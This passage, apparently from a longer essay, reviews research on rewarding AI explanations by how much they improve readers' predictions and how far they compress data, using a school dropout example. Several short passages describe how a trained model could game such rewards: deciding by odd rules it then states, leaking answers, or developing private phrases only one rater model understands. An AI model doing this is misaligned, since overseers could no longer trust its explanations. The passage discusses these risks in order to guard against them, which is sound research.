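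The experiment tests explanations of a model's behaviour, not of the world. The outcome is the model's decision about the next patient, whether or not that patient has heart disease. A model that diagnosed patients by their star signs would score well if its explanations gave star signs as the reason. To test a claim about heart disease this way, the scorer would have to use the patient's actual condition as the outcome.

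Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes, depending on the model family. They take the consistent difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. For an insight reward, it matters more that the difference is small. Another model that knew only the question and the answer could supply about nine-tenths of the gain, which suggests that most of it came from a sensible account of how any such model would weigh the facts. Such an account is still useful to a reader, but a high score doesn't show that its author had examined the model's internals.

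Mayne and colleagues suggest that their score could also serve as a training incentive. Training on the score would break one of the conditions for a fair check, because the model that writes the explanation also produces the outcome. The model could raise its score by making decisions with an odd rule that no predictor would guess and then stating the rule. Taking the decisions from a frozen copy of the model would prevent this.

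### An earlier null result

The same kind of test gave a much less encouraging result three years earlier. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions on twelve safety-relevant topics, such as moral dilemmas and harmful requests. They chose questions without objectively correct answers because a text that taught calculus, for example, would help a predictor guess the model's answers to calculus questions without explaining anything about the model.

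Mills and colleagues studied two models, with three and seven billion parameters, which were small even then. For each new question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations, and estimated the model's probability of answering yes. They scored each estimate by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probability, so lower scores were better. They tried four kinds of explanation: the model's own account of its reasoning, a similar question that had received a different answer, and two ways of listing the words that had most influenced the answer.

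None of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped. The average divergence without explanations was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 or 0.10 for the smaller model and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the larger one. There were a few exceptions in both directions. On questions about flattery, showing a contrasting case reduced the smaller model's divergence from 0.19 to 0.15. On questions about situational awareness, the larger model's own accounts raised its divergence from 0.12 to 0.27.

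A null result could mean that the predictor couldn't use explanations. To check, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 accurate explanations of it. Even a vague description reduced the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least for something as simple as a formula with five variables.

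At least two differences could account for the contrast with the 2026 result. The models Mayne and colleagues studied are far more capable and presumably explain themselves better. Their predictors also saw only one earlier answer instead of ten. The prediction gain from an explanation always depends on what readers already have, and ten examples leave less for it to add.

### Paying a model for what readers gain

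To turn the test into an insight reward, a developer has a model write many explanations, scores each by how accurately raters predict after reading it, and trains the model to write more like the highest-scoring explanations. Four projects come close to this, but they don't all reward the same thing.

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, began by having people answer a general-knowledge question, read a model's rationale, and answer again. For each rationale, the researchers took the majority answer of five people. They called the rationale useful if that answer changed from wrong to right, not useful if it was wrong after reading, and unsure if it was right both times. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, 18% of the rationales were useful, 35% were not useful and 47% were unsure. The models, GPT-3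 and two versions of T5, have long been surpassed, so these proportions are of historical interest.

On these figures, the 18% is only an upper limit on the prediction gain. The "not useful" group combines people who were wrong all along with people who gave up a right answer because of the rationale, and each person who did so reduces the gain. An insight reward that counted only the successes would give full credit to an explanation that misled as many people as it helped.

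Asking people at every step of training would have cost too much, so Joshi and colleagues used two small language models as stand-ins, one answering related questions without the rationale and the other with it. A rationale scored 1 on a question if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if both answers were right, and −1 if the answer was wrong after reading. Its reward was its most common score, which is a rough form of prediction gain. After training with this reward, the share of the smaller T5 model's rationales that people judged useful rose from 15% to 17%, and the share they judged not useful fell from 44% to 40%. The model's own accuracy on the questions fell from 67% to 65%.

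The improvement is small, and the stand-ins are a likely reason. Their reward had an association of only 0.227 with usefulness to people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternatives the researchers tried did much worse, with an association of 0.035 for whether the model had answered correctly and 0.041 for the rationale's similarity to one written by a person.

OpenAI has applied the idea to reward models, which give each answer a number without giving reasons. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) used a method they call ARGO to train a language model to write a rubric that explains the numbers. Another model, the judge, reads the rubric and compares pairs of answers. The rubric scores higher the closer the judge's preferences are to the reward model's, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

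Sodhi and colleagues don't subtract the score the judge would have achieved without a rubric. This makes no difference for training, because the judge and the answers are the same for every rubric, so subtracting that constant baseline wouldn't change how the rubrics rank. It does affect how to read the results. The rubrics reached about 76% accuracy on held-out comparisons for one group of users, but the judge would often have picked the same answer without them, so some of that accuracy isn't due to the rubrics.

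One of the best rubrics for ordinary users described concrete output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and listed a preference for accepting the user's premise over questioning it. This explanation was selected because it helped with prediction, and it also showed the weakness of human ratings that makes outcome checks necessary.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, studied how people choose between gambles, for example \$27 for certain against a 90% chance of \$25 and a 10% chance of \$92. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 13,102 such problems to write out its reasoning and then forecast the proportion of people who would pick each option. The main part of the reward was

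$$R = 1 - |o_B - p_B|$$

where $o_B$ is the forecast for option B and $p_B$ is the proportion who actually chose it. No second reader takes part, so this is not prediction gain. The reward depends on the author's own forecast, and the written reasoning matters only if it changes that forecast.

After training, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning helped a reader make better forecasts. They gave the reasoning, without the final forecast, to a copy of the model from before training. This untrained model's average squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0212, close to the trained model's own 0.0148. With reasoning from two other models, which the team had trained to forecast without reasoning first, the error was 0.0785 and 0.0728. By this measure, rewarding the forecast produced text that was far more useful to a reader. The difference in human ratings was much smaller. Twenty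 volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the untrained model's in 61.5% of comparisons.

However, the reader may have been copying a prediction from the text. Zhu and colleagues removed the formal forecast at the end of each text, but the reasoning often contained a prediction as one of its steps. The reverse swap also suggests copying. When the trained model had to continue from the untrained model's reasoning, its error rose to 0.0695, almost exactly the untrained model's own error. If the reasoning had supplied only considerations, the trained model should have been able to use what it had learned to make a better forecast, so the reasoning had probably all but determined the forecast already.

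Another of their experiments shows that a good forecast can come with a poor explanation. They replaced the human choices with artificial ones that followed a single rule, a preference for the gamble with fewer possible outcomes. The trained model's reward reached 0.97 out of 1. But when the mechanisms in its reasoning were ranked by how often it mentioned them, aversion to complexity, the only one that determined the choices, rose only from about 16th to about 6th. Zhu and colleagues think the model kept mentioning irrelevant mechanisms because the prompt presented the task as one about human choice. The reward gave the model little reason to drop them. They also doubt that this kind of training would discover a new theory, since it mainly draws out ideas the model already has.

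### How an explanation can score without being an insight

An explanation leaks the answer if it gives raters the outcome of a test case and not a reason for it. For example, "This pupil will drop out" would earn full marks whenever it was right. Leakage is easiest when the author knows which case raters will face, so the remedy is to test each explanation on cases other than the one that prompted it. In *ALMANACS*, the predictor was given explanations of earlier questions but not of the one it was predicting. The scorer can also show raters the explanation without the case description. If they still predict the outcome, the explanation contains the answer.

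Joshi and colleagues show how new types of question can test whether a reader understood an explanation. One question was whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland. A person had written a rationale giving the Kremlin's area as 68 acres and Disneyland's as 85, so the answer is yes. The researchers also asked whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland, to which the answer is no. A reader who had picked up only a "yes" from the rationale, without understanding the comparison, would get this second question wrong.

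New questions can also expose false statements that happen to lead to a right answer. One rationale in the useful category concerned whether the gangster Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It placed the movement's start in the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. Readers correctly concluded that he could have. If the scorer had asked the same question about Abraham Lincoln, who died in 1865, the rationale would have led readers to the wrong answer.

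An explanation can help readers predict outcomes by listing facts instead of giving a principle. A table of completion rates for each of 60 postcodes might help raters predict next year's pupils about as well as claim 4 does, but it wouldn't help anyone design a course. Mills and colleagues describe an extreme case, where the "explanation" of a model is a copy of its weights and allows perfect prediction with almost no understanding. A length limit removes the worst of these explanations, and testing on a different course removes more, because the postcode table would no longer apply. Imitative generalization, a proposal discussed with description length, weighs how plausible an explanation is in advance against how well people predict with it.

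Training against a single model rater creates another risk. The reward requires only that the rater's predictions improve, so the text may help in ways that people couldn't follow. Over many rounds of training, a phrase such as "broadly speaking" could come to mean "predict a dropout" to that one rater. Less drastically, the text could come to suit the rater's quirks. One safeguard is to train with some raters and test with others, including people. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five predictors, and when they compared a model's own explanations with substitutes, they excluded predictors from the same family as either model that wrote the explanations. The scorer can also have an unrelated model paraphrase each explanation before raters see it, which would destroy most private codes but leave an ordinary explanation intact.

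The opposite failure is that a correct idea gets no credit because raters can't apply it. If claim 4 were given as a regression coefficient, many teachers would ignore it and predict as before. The scorer can test raters with an explanation already known to be right, as Mills and colleagues did with their formula, and exclude those whose predictions don't improve. But a rater who can use a coefficient might also notice the pattern in the attendance register unaided, and claim 4 would again get no credit. Ideally, raters should resemble the people the explanation is meant for, but for a new scientific idea those people may be few and expensive to hire.

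### Good predictions from the wrong cause

Claim 3 credits morning study with the effect of parents' supervision. It is harder to deal with because its predictions are sound. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pupils log in before noon, and 400 of them finish, compared with 200 of the other 500. Raters who read claim 3 will predict that the late starters drop out, and they will be right about 700 pupils. The resulting gain is 10 points, or 0.25 when normalized. Better raters, more cases or a stricter length limit would not remove this gain.

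An intervention would test whether lesson timing affects completion. The school could pick 100 unsupervised pupils who usually log in later and move their lessons to the morning. If timing makes no difference, about 40 will finish, as they would have anyway. Raters who trust claim 3 will put each pupil's chance of finishing at 80%, while raters without it will stay at 60%. Both groups predict that everyone will finish, so the claim's gain in accuracy is zero. But the claim worsens the logarithmic score by about 0.43 bits per pupil.

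He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use the results of interventions as the training signal. Their system explains why a reward model scored one answer above another, for instance because the better answer was organised into steps. A language model then adds that feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the explanation becomes a positive training example. Otherwise, it becomes a negative one. This signal doesn't include readers' predictions, so it doesn't reward prediction gain, but He and colleagues do use readers to evaluate the results.

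That evaluation shows that explanations can be much better at predicting a score than at identifying what causes it. A reader model saw a pair of answers and one proposed explanation, and had to say which answer would score higher if the explanation were the only criterion. In one experiment, training raised the reader's accuracy from 74% to 92%, and the share of explanations that passed both interventions rose from 32% to 48%. So after training, nearly all the explanations pointed the reader to the right answer, but only about half moved the score as expected in both directions.

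Imperfect editing probably accounts for some of the failures. The reader's task was also easy, because the system had written each explanation for the same pair, knowing which answer had scored higher. The same weakness lets leaked answers through, and testing explanations on new pairs would give a fairer comparison. The result still favours interventions wherever a scorer can carry them out. With a reward model, an intervention requires only one edit and a new score. With the online course it takes a term, and for many claims about history or the economy it is impossible.

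### People or models as raters

Researchers still check model raters against people, but people are slow. To compare GPT-4 with human predictors, Mills and colleagues employed ten people for 40 hours each to work through 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. Joshi and colleagues put people through several rounds of qualification tests, used five for each item, and paid them more than \$15 an hour.

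Training needs far more predictions than that. Zhu and colleagues' model wrote 12 answers to each of 13,102 problems in each of three passes, producing about 470,000 pieces of reasoning. Having a person make one prediction from each, at 13 minutes per prediction and \$15 an hour, would cost roughly \$1.5 million. At one minute each, the total would still be about \$118,000. One prediction also provides very little information about an explanation, and a score as precise as the one for claim 4 would take hundreds.

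Using models as raters makes it practical to collect many predictions. Mayne and colleagues' main experiment involved 1.26 million, counting both conditions for each combination of model, pair and predictor. Training can also be quick. On a single graphics processor, He and colleagues trained their smaller explainers in about three and a half hours, though they also needed commercial models to edit the answers.

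The cheaper model raters are useful only to the extent that they respond to explanations as people do, and the evidence is mixed. In *ALMANACS*, tests with people and with GPT-4 both found that no type of explanation clearly helped overall, but the results differed on particular topics. Some explanations helped people predict a model's hiring decisions but did not help GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every task, so Mills and colleagues warn that a model rater is more likely to miss a helpful explanation than to credit a useless one. The low association that Joshi and colleagues found came from much weaker models acting as readers.

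Both comparisons date from 2023. Current models are far better at applying an explanation, but also better at managing without one, so the gap between what helps them and what helps a teacher may have widened. A developer who wants explanations for people could use model raters for most of the training and periodically have people repeat the test on a random sample. If the models' gain keeps rising while the people's gain stays flat, the system is now learning to score well with its raters rather than to explain.

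## Short descriptions that still predict new data

Prediction gain ignores the size of the explanation, so the table of completion rates for 60 postcodes could earn as much as claim 4. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, charges for the explanation as well as for its errors. The total is

$$L = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{data} \mid \text{explanation})$$

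with both lengths in bits. The second term is the length of the extra message that a reader who has the explanation still needs in order to reconstruct the data exactly. An explanation pays for itself if it shortens that message by more bits than it takes to state.

### Why a forecast is also a code

Suppose the school wants to send its 1,000 outcomes to an education office that already has the attendance registers. Writing 1 for each pupil who finished and 0 for each who dropped out takes 1,000 bits. A better code uses short codewords for likely outcomes and long ones for unlikely outcomes. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the message is shortest on average when an outcome with probability $p$ gets $-\log_2 p$ bits. This length is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so a forecast that scores one bit better makes the message one bit shorter.

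No single codeword can be 0.37 bits long, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole sequence at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible outcome for the first pupil a slice as wide as its probability. It keeps the slice for the outcome that happened, divides that slice in the same way for the second pupil, and continues to the last. The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities given to the outcomes that happened, and the message is a number inside that slice. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, note that the message is less than two bits longer than the sum of the ideal lengths. The receiver decodes the message by making the same forecasts in the same order.

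For the online course, the ideal lengths are:

| Forecast | Bits if the pupil finishes | Bits if the pupil drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (60% finish) | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Attended session two (77% finish) | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| Missed session two (20% finish) | 2.32 | 0.32 |

Encoding the 1,000 outcomes takes about 971 bits with the base rate and about 760 with claim 4, a saving of about 211 bits. The claim makes the message longer for pupils whose outcomes it predicts wrongly, such as the 60 who missed session two and finished anyway, but it saves more bits on the others.

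Stating the claim also takes bits. A good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly one bit per character, so suppose the sentence and its two percentages take 120 bits more than stating the base rate. The net saving is then about 91 bits. In a school with 200 such pupils, the claim would shorten the encoding of the outcomes by only about 42 bits, which is less than the 120 bits needed to state it. The saving would match those 120 bits at around 570 pupils. Claim 1, about rhythm and readiness, never reaches that point because it saves no bits on the outcomes.

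Counting the length of the statement also corrects for searching the school's 100 irrelevant facts for one that happens to fit. A fact that only just passes the 5% significance test shortens the message by about 2.8 bits. Specifying one fact out of 100 adds $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, so the claim makes the message longer overall, even before counting the rest of the statement.

### Scoring each pupil before learning from them

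Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", removes the need to state the percentages. The forecaster starts out knowing nothing about completion rates, forecasts one pupil, pays for the outcome, and only then learns from it. The total is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_t \mid x_t, \text{ earlier cases, explanation})$$

where $x_t$ is the record of pupil $t$ and $y_t$ is the outcome. One simple forecaster uses the probability $(k+1)/(m+2)$ after seeing $m$ pupils of the same kind, $k$ of whom finished. The first pupil gets a probability of 1/2 and costs exactly one bit. If that pupil finishes, the next one gets 2/3.

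Without claim 4, this forecaster uses 975.6 bits on the 1,000 pupils. With the claim, it keeps separate counts for pupils who attended session two and pupils who missed it, and uses 768.2 bits. The reduction of 207.4 bits is slightly smaller than before because the forecaster has to learn two rates instead of one. Each pupil is held-out data when scored, so remembering earlier pupils helps only if later ones resemble them.

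The claim's author could still have read all the outcomes first, so the scorer takes the claim from this year's data and counts the bits on next year's. Suppose session two turns out not to matter, and 60% of both groups finish. A forecast that uses the old percentages of 20% and 77% will need about 239 more bits than the base rate. A prequential forecaster would relearn the rates from the new data and need only about 4 more. Relearning the rates therefore tests whether session two matters, but hardly tests whether the author got the size or even the direction of the effect right. To test those, the scorer has to fix the percentages in advance.

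### Charging a theory for everything it could have fitted

Some theories are short to state but flexible enough to fit almost anything, so counting words or adjustable numbers can undercharge them. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, deals with this by treating economic theories as codes. For a theory with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the description length of a dataset $x$ is

$$L(x) = -\log P_{\hat\theta(x)}(x) + \log \sum_{u} P_{\hat\theta(u)}(u)$$

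where $\hat\theta(x)$ is the parameter setting that fits $x$ best. The first term measures how badly the theory fits the data that occurred. The second goes through every dataset $u$ that could have occurred, lets the theory fit each one as well as it can, and adds up the resulting probabilities. A theory that could fit any of 16 possible results perfectly gets a complexity charge of $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. Naming the result outright also takes 4 bits, so the theory saves nothing whichever result occurs. An empty explanation that fits everything gets the same treatment.

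Cueva tested the penalty on two theories of how people value gambles. In expected utility theory, people value extra money less as they get richer, while in dual theory they distort the probabilities. Both versions had two adjustable parameters, so the standard selection criteria AIC and BIC, which base their penalties on the number of parameters, penalised them equally. Cueva generated 10,000 artificial datasets from each theory, with noisy valuations of 50 gambles, and checked which theory each criterion selected.

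Every criterion chose dual theory about 99% of the time when dual theory generated the data. When expected utility generated the data, AIC and BIC chose it only 48% of the time, because dual theory was flexible enough to fit the noise, while MDL chose it 99% of the time. MDL's complexity penalty was 1.88 nats for expected utility and 5.12 nats for dual theory (about 2.7 and 7.4 bits), so dual theory needed a clearly better fit to be chosen.

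Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the data and predicts it from the rest, chose expected utility, the correct theory, in only 68% of those datasets. Cueva attributes this to expected utility's two parameters, which have overlapping effects and are hard to estimate separately, making the theory's predictions unstable. With small samples, a length penalty can therefore be a useful addition to a held-out test. But in these simulations one of the two candidate theories was always true, and someone making real insight claims can't assume that.

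Cueva also reanalysed real choices from a game in which two people decide in turn whether to cooperate. Economists had scored each theory by the share of choices it predicted minus the share of all possible choices it allowed. Among theories that only ruled choices in or out, the best scored above zero but made the description of the data longer. Only versions that gave probabilities to the choices shortened it. Compressing the data is therefore a stricter test than predicting better than chance.

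The complexity penalty also depends on the experiment. If all the gambles have similar payoffs, a theory about how people value money can make few distinct predictions, so its penalty is smaller. A scorer can calculate the penalty before collecting any data and see which theories the design will fail to tell apart.

### Paying for fewer bits

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward of this kind for curious machines. It pays for compression progress, which is the number of bits a learner saves on its past observations by improving its own model:

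$$r = L_{\text{old model}}(\text{history}) - L_{\text{new model}}(\text{history})$$

This rule gives no reward for random noise, because no model can compress it, or for a familiar pattern, because the old model already compresses it. It would reward claim 4 only the first time somebody proposed it. A machine could still manufacture patterns that are easy to learn but useless, so an insight reward also needs data from outside the system.

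Qin and Zhang measure progress by adding components to a fixed system. A component's value is the average message length without it minus the average length with it. Their five small experiments test language-model systems with tools, document search and similar aids, but an explanation could also be a component. Measuring in bits can show an improvement that a success rate misses, as when a system still fails nearly every task but has become less wrong. However, a component's value depends on what the system already contains. Claim 3, about morning study, saves about 125 bits when it is the only claim. If many of the same pupils log in late and miss session two, it will save much less when added after claim 4 than before it. A developer who rewards several authors therefore has to choose an order for adding their claims or average over many orders.

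The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, uses similar accounting for explanations of neural networks. Its surprise accounting adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour once a reader accepts the explanation. Suppose a circuit with eight switches outputs "yes" in all 256 positions. Treating every output as a coin toss gives 256 bits of surprise. If the explanation is that the circuit computes "switch one is on or switch one is off", no surprise remains, and the explanation takes only a few bits to state. Because the behaviour is known from the start, the total tests how completely the explanation accounts for that behaviour, not whether it predicts new data.

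#### Scoring rules that a language model proposes

Barber, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty*, applied length and fit directly to written hypotheses. They used Mini-ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees small coloured grids before and after some change and has to apply the same change to a new grid. GPT-4 proposed several rules in English for each puzzle. Each rule's score was

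$$S(h) = \left(1 - \frac{L(h) - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right) \times \text{accuracy}(h)$$

where $L(h)$ is the rule's length in tokens and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the pool. The rules then voted on the colour of each cell, with weights in proportion to their scores.

Barber and colleagues reported results on three puzzles. In the first, the length-weighted vote got 64% of cells right, compared with 48% for Bayesian model averaging, which weighted the same rules by fit alone. Both methods got every cell right in the second. In the third, which had 20 candidate rules instead of six, the length-weighted vote got 60% and Bayesian model averaging got 64%. Three puzzles are too few to establish which method is better, and the rules came from GPT-4, now an old model, and were often wrong.

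The formula also departs from MDL. In the theory that inspired it, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, whatever the other hypotheses are. Here the length penalty depends on the pool, so adding one very long rule makes all the others look simpler. In the second case, the correct rule moved a shape to the centre of the grid, but one candidate claimed that the shape rotated. The length-based score gave this false rule 18% of the weight, presumably because the rule was short, while fit alone gave it 3%. A developer could fix the formula by converting both terms into bits and adding them.

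#### Short programs as theories

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called NEO that explains a change between two observations as a program, a sequence of learned operations. In one of its worlds, an object moves around a ten-by-ten grid. NEO is given the grid before and after a hidden series of moves and infers a program, which the scorer then runs from a different starting position. The program will work there only if it describes the moves rather than storing the final picture.

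One comparison system summarised each change as a single list of continuous numbers. Trained on a third of the possible combinations of moves, it reproduced the original outcome 97.5% of the time on familiar combinations, but it was right only 0.1% of the time from a new starting position, because it had encoded the outcome itself. NEO transferred correctly on 93% of tests with combinations it had never seen, and on 85% with programs longer than any in its training.

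NEO chooses a program's length by multiplying its error after $k$ operations by $\lambda^k$ and picking the $k$ that gives the smallest result, so a $\lambda$ above 1 penalises length. At 1.2 the penalty was too strong. The system learned a few tangled operations that each stood for several moves, and transfer to unseen combinations was only 16%, compared with 98% for the same version without the stronger penalty. A $\lambda$ of 1 applies no penalty and 0.8 favours longer programs, yet both settings produced programs of about the right length. These results complicate Baek and colleagues' claim that NEO's success supports the MDL principle. In this simple world, sharing the same operations across many examples may have mattered more than penalising length.

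### Readers with limited computing power

Classical information theory can give strange results about insight because it assumes a reader who can calculate anything. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program, so by this measure a billion of its digits contain very little information, even though a reader without the secret seed cannot predict the next digit.

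Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, redefine the two parts of description length for a reader with a limited computing budget $T$. They consider only models $P$ that can run within that budget and choose

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big( |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big] \Big)$$

The length of the chosen model, $|P^*|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this reader can learn from it. The other term is time-bounded entropy, the amount of information the reader has to treat as random. The pseudorandom digits have almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy.

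Conway's Game of Life shows why this matters for explanations. A few short rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step, so a reader with unlimited computing power could simulate any future grid exactly. A reader with limited computing power would do better to learn that certain patterns, called gliders, hold together and travel across the grid. This fact follows entirely from the rules, but knowing it still saves that reader many bits. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it, but epiplexity is one way to measure how much it helps reasoners with limited computing power.

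Finzi and colleagues suggest a rough estimate from a model's training record. They plot the model's loss, in bits per example, during training and take the area between that curve and the final loss. The online course gives a small version of the same calculation. The prequential forecaster with claim 4 used 768.2 bits, whereas a forecaster who knew both rates from the beginning would have used 759.4. Learning the rates therefore took about 9 bits.

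Epiplexity would make a poor insight reward by itself, because it measures how much there is to learn, not how efficiently someone has explained it. Rewarding a larger $|P^*|$ could encourage complicated explanations. The useful quantity to reward is the fall in total description length for a specified reader. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the learned structure will help with any particular task.

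That specification has to include the reader's prior knowledge. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices may learn a lot from them, but if it already has the program's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse. Similarly, claim 4 is worth 211 bits to an office that has never looked at session two and nothing to one that already uses it.

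### Judging plausibility instead of counting words

A description length is also a statement about belief. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), on the automated search for equations, writes the total as

$$L = -\log p(m) - \log p(D \mid m)$$

where $p(m)$ is the plausibility of model $m$ before anyone sees the data $D$. An explanation with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore costs about 10 bits, and one with a prior probability of 1 in a million costs about 20. The shortest description belongs to the explanation that is most probable after seeing the data. This leaves open who should set the prior. A count of words or program steps is one answer, and human judgment is another.

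Imitative generalization, which Christiano proposed in 2020 and Beth Barnes explained in more detail in 2021, uses human judgment. It is meant for cases where people can't study all the data themselves but could make good predictions from a summary of its lessons. If $z$ is such a summary, the procedure looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big( \log \text{prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, z) \Big)$$

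People supply both terms. They judge how plausible $z$ is, and they use $z$ to predict the outcome $y$ for individual cases $x$. Asking them about every candidate would take too long, so one model learns to imitate their plausibility judgments and another their predictions. A search then looks for the best $z$. People use the winning $z^*$ to predict outcomes for a sample of the new cases, and a final model learns to imitate those predictions and handles the rest.

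Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled set happens to be standing on snow, but in the new set some are on grass. An image classifier could learn the rule "if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, the dog is a husky", which fits every labelled photo. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" also fits every labelled photo, so the sum over the data can't distinguish the two rules.

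Judging by length might well favour the wrong rule, because counting white pixels takes a line of code, whereas recognising a fluffy dog takes an entire vision system. But people know that breeds differ in anatomy, not scenery. If they give the snow rule a prior probability of 1 in a million and the wolf rule 1 in 1,000, the prior favours the wolf rule by about 10 bits. They then use the wolf rule to label the new photos and recognise the husky on the grass, even if they had never heard of huskies.

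#### Explanations that people have to use

In imitative generalization, people use $z$ to make the predictions, so an explanation that didn't help them would lower the score. A simpler scheme would train a system to predict outcomes and attach an explanation, with a penalty if the explanation looks suspicious, but nothing would connect the explanation to the prediction. The system could classify huskies by the snow in the photos and write a sensible paragraph about ears and tails. Zhu and colleagues' model kept citing irrelevant mechanisms, which shows that this worry is realistic.

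The imitating models learn what people would predict with summaries like those in the training sample. If the search moves far from that sample, it may find a $z$ that scores well only because the models no longer imitate people accurately. The proposal therefore calls for new human judgments as the search proceeds.

#### Can people assign a prior to a library?

The most persistent objection concerns $\text{prior}(z)$. One critic pointed out that people are bad at judging the probability of even fairly simple statements, which is the main reason we need science. Defenders replied that science mostly collects data and tests how well theories fit it. Infinitely many theories fit any dataset, so scientists already rely on a sense of which ones are reasonable. People also don't have to name a probability, because comparing two versions of $z$ is enough to guide the search.

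That reply works for a page of text, but a summary that covers everything a neural network learns might fill a library. Suppose it contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. This is a penalty of about 14.5 bits, which is small for such a long list. But real statements depend on one another. If all 1,000 restate the same fact, the correct penalty is only 0.0145 bits, and if two of them contradict each other, it is infinite.

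People can check only a few statements at a time, which may not be enough to judge a whole list. Suppose a list makes three statements about one roll of a four-sided die, "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 2 or 3". Each has a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with a probability of 1/4, but all three can never be true together. If the last statement were "it is 1 or 4" instead, the probabilities for each statement and each pair would stay the same, but all three would be true together with a probability of 1/4, or 2 bits. A judge who examined only pairs would give both lists the same prior, even though the first list is impossible.

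Christiano hoped that AI assistants could help people judge a large $z$, for instance by debating its weak points. People could also represent $z$ as a neural network with labels describing what each part does, but then the difficulty is checking the labels. Barnes said that imitative generalization is a research proposal, not a finished algorithm. Having people judge plausibility seems much more practical for an insight reward, where each claim is typically a sentence or a paragraph.

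### Padding, memorized cases and shortcuts

Padding lowers a description-length score because the length of every sentence is subtracted from the score. At one bit per character, a 300-character paragraph that adds nothing would lower the score by 300 bits, three times claim 4's net saving.

Memorizing the data doesn't help either. A list of the 400 pupils who dropped out leaves nothing more to explain, but it takes about 966 bits, nearly as many as the outcomes did, and can't predict who will drop out next year. The postcode table does a little better. Even with each rate rounded to the nearest ten percentage points, its 60 rates take about 208 bits. A table that predicted as well as claim 4 would save 211 bits, before counting the bits needed to name the postcodes. With several thousand pupils, the table would save more bits than it took, though claim 4 would still beat it.

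There is also a mathematical reason to trust short rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate a standard result for a rule $f$ that fits all $n$ training cases without error. If new cases come from the same source, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \frac{|f| \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|f|$ is the rule's length in bits. Few short rules exist, so it would take a remarkable coincidence for one of them to fit many cases and still be badly wrong. A 120-bit rule that fits 1,000 cases perfectly has, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 8.6% on new ones.

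#### Held-out cases with the same accidents

The guarantee holds only for new data from the same source. Yang and colleagues give the example of a learner that must recognise strings of zeros followed by an equal number of ones. Among strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing these two can be shorter than stating the rule, so an MDL learner may choose the list and then reject 000111.

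In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained small language models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model was given all the working so far, including steps from other parts of the problem, while the other was given only the part it was solving. On held-out problems no longer than those in training, both were right at least 99.6% of the time. When the working was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the training limit, the model given all the working was right 14.2% of the time, and the restricted model was right 99.6% of the time.

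Yang and colleagues argue that the first model had learned shortcuts, such as copying a number from elsewhere in the working that happened to match the answer in training. They prove that any such shortcut that is shorter than every rule based only on the relevant text must fail somewhere when the surroundings change. Neural networks don't literally search for the shortest rule, so the proof only suggests what happened in the experiment. Restricting what the model could see fixed the problem, but the researchers had to know in advance what was relevant, which is often still in question when someone claims an insight.

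Claim 3 is this kind of shortcut. Parents who supervise their children's study this year will probably do the same next year, so morning log-ins will again predict completion and save about 125 bits per 1,000 pupils. Testing more pupils from the same school will only make the claim look better. A fairer test would change the lesson times or use a different population, where supervision and morning study don't go together.

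#### The language sets the price

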